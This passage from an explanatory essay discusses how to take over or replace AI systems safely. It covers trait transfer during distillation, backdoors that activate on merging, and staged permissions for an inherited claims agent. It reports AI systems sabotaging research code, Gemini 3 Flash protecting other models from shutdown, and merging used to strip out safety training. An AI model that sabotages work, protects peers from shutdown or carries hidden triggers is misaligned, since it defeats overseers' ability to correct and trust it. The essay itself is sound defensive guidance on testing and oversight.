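Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context. They trained one student under an instruction that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, it mentioned wolves in 98 percent of answers about its favourite animal, but in only 1 percent when the instruction called it Qwen. An effect this dependent on context is less likely to arise by accident, but easier to miss. A tester should therefore try the successor under its training instructions, its new instructions and no instructions.

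*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes STIFLE, a method that identifies and blocks a hidden trait during distillation, even if the tester does not know what trait to look for. The experiments cover only one small model. The method assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, so it may miss a trait that appears only in response to a trigger.

### A fault that passed between Gemini models

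Google DeepMind has described a real case of an unwanted behaviour passing from one model to another. Owain Evans, who worked on the original owl experiments and directs the research group Truthful AI, discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Gemini models, whose training data ended before 2026, tended to contradict users who said it was 2026 and to treat the date as science fiction or a hypothetical. DeepMind's alignment team found that this habit could pass from one Gemini model to another through training data, even after the team had filtered out examples of it.

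The two models differed in size and did not share a base model. Evans therefore thinks this was probably not subliminal learning in the strict sense. The filter may have missed subtle associations with the habit in the remaining text.

Whichever explanation is right, anyone replacing a system faces the same practical problem. Engineers removed the examples of a known fault that they found in the data, and the fault could still reach the new model. This particular habit is easy to test for directly, because a tester only has to mention the date. Few other faults are as easy to test for, and nobody can write a direct test for a fault they do not know about. Before distilling, the new owner should therefore ask the people who ran the old system for any complaints and incident reports about it, and turn each one into a test for the successor.

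### Merging weights

Weight merging involves no further training, but it requires models with the same structure, usually ones that developers have fine-tuned from a common base, so that each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other. Subtracting the base from a model leaves the changes that fine-tuning made. The developer adds a share of each model's changes to the base:

merged = base + Σ λᵢ(modelᵢ − base),

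where λᵢ is the share for model i.

Suppose a base model has two weights, (1, 1), rather than the billions in a real model. Fine-tuning changes it by (3, 0) to make model A, (4, 1), and by (0, 3) to make model B, (1, 4). If the developer adds both changes to the base in full, the merged model is (4, 4), and if the developer adds half of each, it is (2.5, 2.5).

Suppose a harmful behaviour appears only when both numbers are above 3. The full-strength merge shows it, but A, B and the half-strength merge do not, so testing only A and B would miss it. If the behaviour instead needed only the first number to be above 3, A would show it and the half-strength merge would not, so merging can also weaken a fault.

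Researchers have found both inherited and new faults in merged models. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which unsafe behaviour spread from one source model to the merged one. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which hidden triggers in image classifiers survived merging, and a 2025 method for building models that seem harmless separately but contain a trigger once merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models' safety training, which merging can undermine even if each source model looks safe.

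Most of this research concerns deliberate attacks, so it shows what can happen but not how often an ordinary merge goes wrong. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that none of their sources did, and that nobody can test every possible input. It also describes methods that merge only selected layers to preserve a model's safety training. The same arithmetic can also remove safety training, by subtracting the changes that the training made to the model.

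A merged model can also share weaknesses with related models. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* reports attacks that work against a whole family of merged models. A company that merges its model with a popular public one should therefore include known attacks on related models in its tests. It should test the merged model itself, combined in the exact proportions it plans to use, and repeat the tests if those proportions change.

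### Running the old system whole

The new owner can also leave the old system intact and connect it to its own systems. This keeps the weights, memory, tools and any other agents that work with the system. Testing is simpler in one way, because the past logs still record the behaviour of the model in use. But the system also keeps its old permissions and sources of instruction, much as the CNDP's officers kept their men and their income inside Congo's army. Wagner's fighters in Russia, by contrast, lost their separate command.

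An organisation that takes over an AI system should test it again, because the seller may sincerely call it safe after testing it with different users, tools and instructions. Outside testing is practical, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed when they assessed each other's models in 2025. In another exercise, Anthropic had a person and an automated auditing agent examine a set of models. They identified three that were overtly trying to sabotage the company's work and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

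That result covers only a few models, and the sabotage was overt. Inspecting an old system's work is less reliable. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026* (2026) summarises a study of 11 sabotaged research codebases in which the best AI auditor scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People with AI help did slightly worse. Code that an inherited agent wrote therefore needs its own tests, even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong.

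**The receiving organisation should break up inherited groups of agents and shared memories.** Gemini 3 Flash protected other models from shutdown when it had worked well with them, and an inherited memory could contain a record of such work. The same April 2026 summary reports that groups of agents do better on business goals but worse on ethics than a single agent using the same model, because responsibility is spread among them. Testing each agent alone could therefore miss a problem that appears only in the group.

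The new owner can give each agent a fresh memory, keep the old one as a read-only archive, and copy only the entries someone has checked. This loses some useful knowledge, such as which suppliers often send incorrect invoices. Separating agents is still much easier than separating soldiers, who may depend on their comrades for protection.

An absorbed agent may still take orders from its former owner's software, from other agents, or from a supplier who can update its settings remotely. The new owner should give one team the power to change the agent's standing instructions and should block every other route. The old system's engineers can still advise that team, since they probably know the system best.

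**Permissions should widen in stages, and staff should be able to roll back.** The agent should start with new, limited credentials, and staff should cancel the old ones. It should gain more access when it passes tests, not on a fixed date. Sudan's generals could not agree whether merging their forces should take two years or ten, but meeting either deadline would not have shown that the forces were ready. Staff should also rehearse the rollback, since Knight Capital made its losses worse by returning to an older version of its software.

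The evidence for the precautions in this section varies widely:

| Precaution | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Screening or filtering inherited data | Tested, and harmful traits got through in several experiments |
| Choosing a student with a different base model | Tested on small models; usually weakens transfer but may not prevent it |
| Removing labels that identify the source of data | Worked in one experiment where researchers knew the trigger |
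| Testing the finished model's behaviour | Found overt saboteurs; can miss behaviour that depends on a trigger |
| Breaking up groups and shared memories | Analogy with armies, plus indirect evidence from experiments on groups of agents |
| One chain of instruction | Analogy and ordinary security practice |
| Widening permissions in stages | Analogy and ordinary engineering practice |

### Staged permissions after a takeover

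Suppose the insurer decides to keep its rival's claims agent running after all. Before connecting it to anything, staff copy it to an isolated machine and test it on old claims whose correct outcomes they know. They add ambiguous cases in which a drastic action is available but unnecessary, such as closing a customer's account over a missing form. They run each case with the rival's name and templates, with the insurer's own, and with neither, to see whether the agent's behaviour depends on these.

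The agent then recommends decisions on live claims, but a person makes them. If it handles 600 claims without a serious error, the insurer can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that its rate of serious errors is below about 3/600, or 0.5 percent.

The insurer now lets the agent pay claims of up to $100 by itself. If it makes 2,000 payments a month, up to 10 could be wrong, at a cost of at most $1,000. In general, after n claims without a serious error, the monthly exposure is about

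(3/n) × payments per month × payment limit.

After three months and 6,000 payments without a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate falls to 0.05 percent, or one wrong payment a month. The insurer could then raise the limit to $1,000 and keep its exposure at about $1,000 a month.

This calculation assumes that later claims resemble earlier ones. Larger claims often involve lawyers, injuries or fraud, so a good record on small claims is weak evidence that the agent will handle larger ones well. The agent should therefore go back to making recommendations each time it starts on a new kind of claim. A payment limit also doesn't help customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses, so a person should review refusals from the beginning.

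A hidden trigger could survive every stage if none of the 6,600 claims contained it. Stedman found a similar difficulty with spoilers who sign a peace agreement. The insurer should therefore keep a payment limit that the agent cannot change, however good its record.

The insurer should also decide in advance what will send the agent back a stage. One serious error might be enough, or one attempt to use a tool it does not yet have permission to use. Going back is possible only if people can still do the work, so the insurer should keep some of the rival's claims staff and have them process a day's claims by hand every few months.
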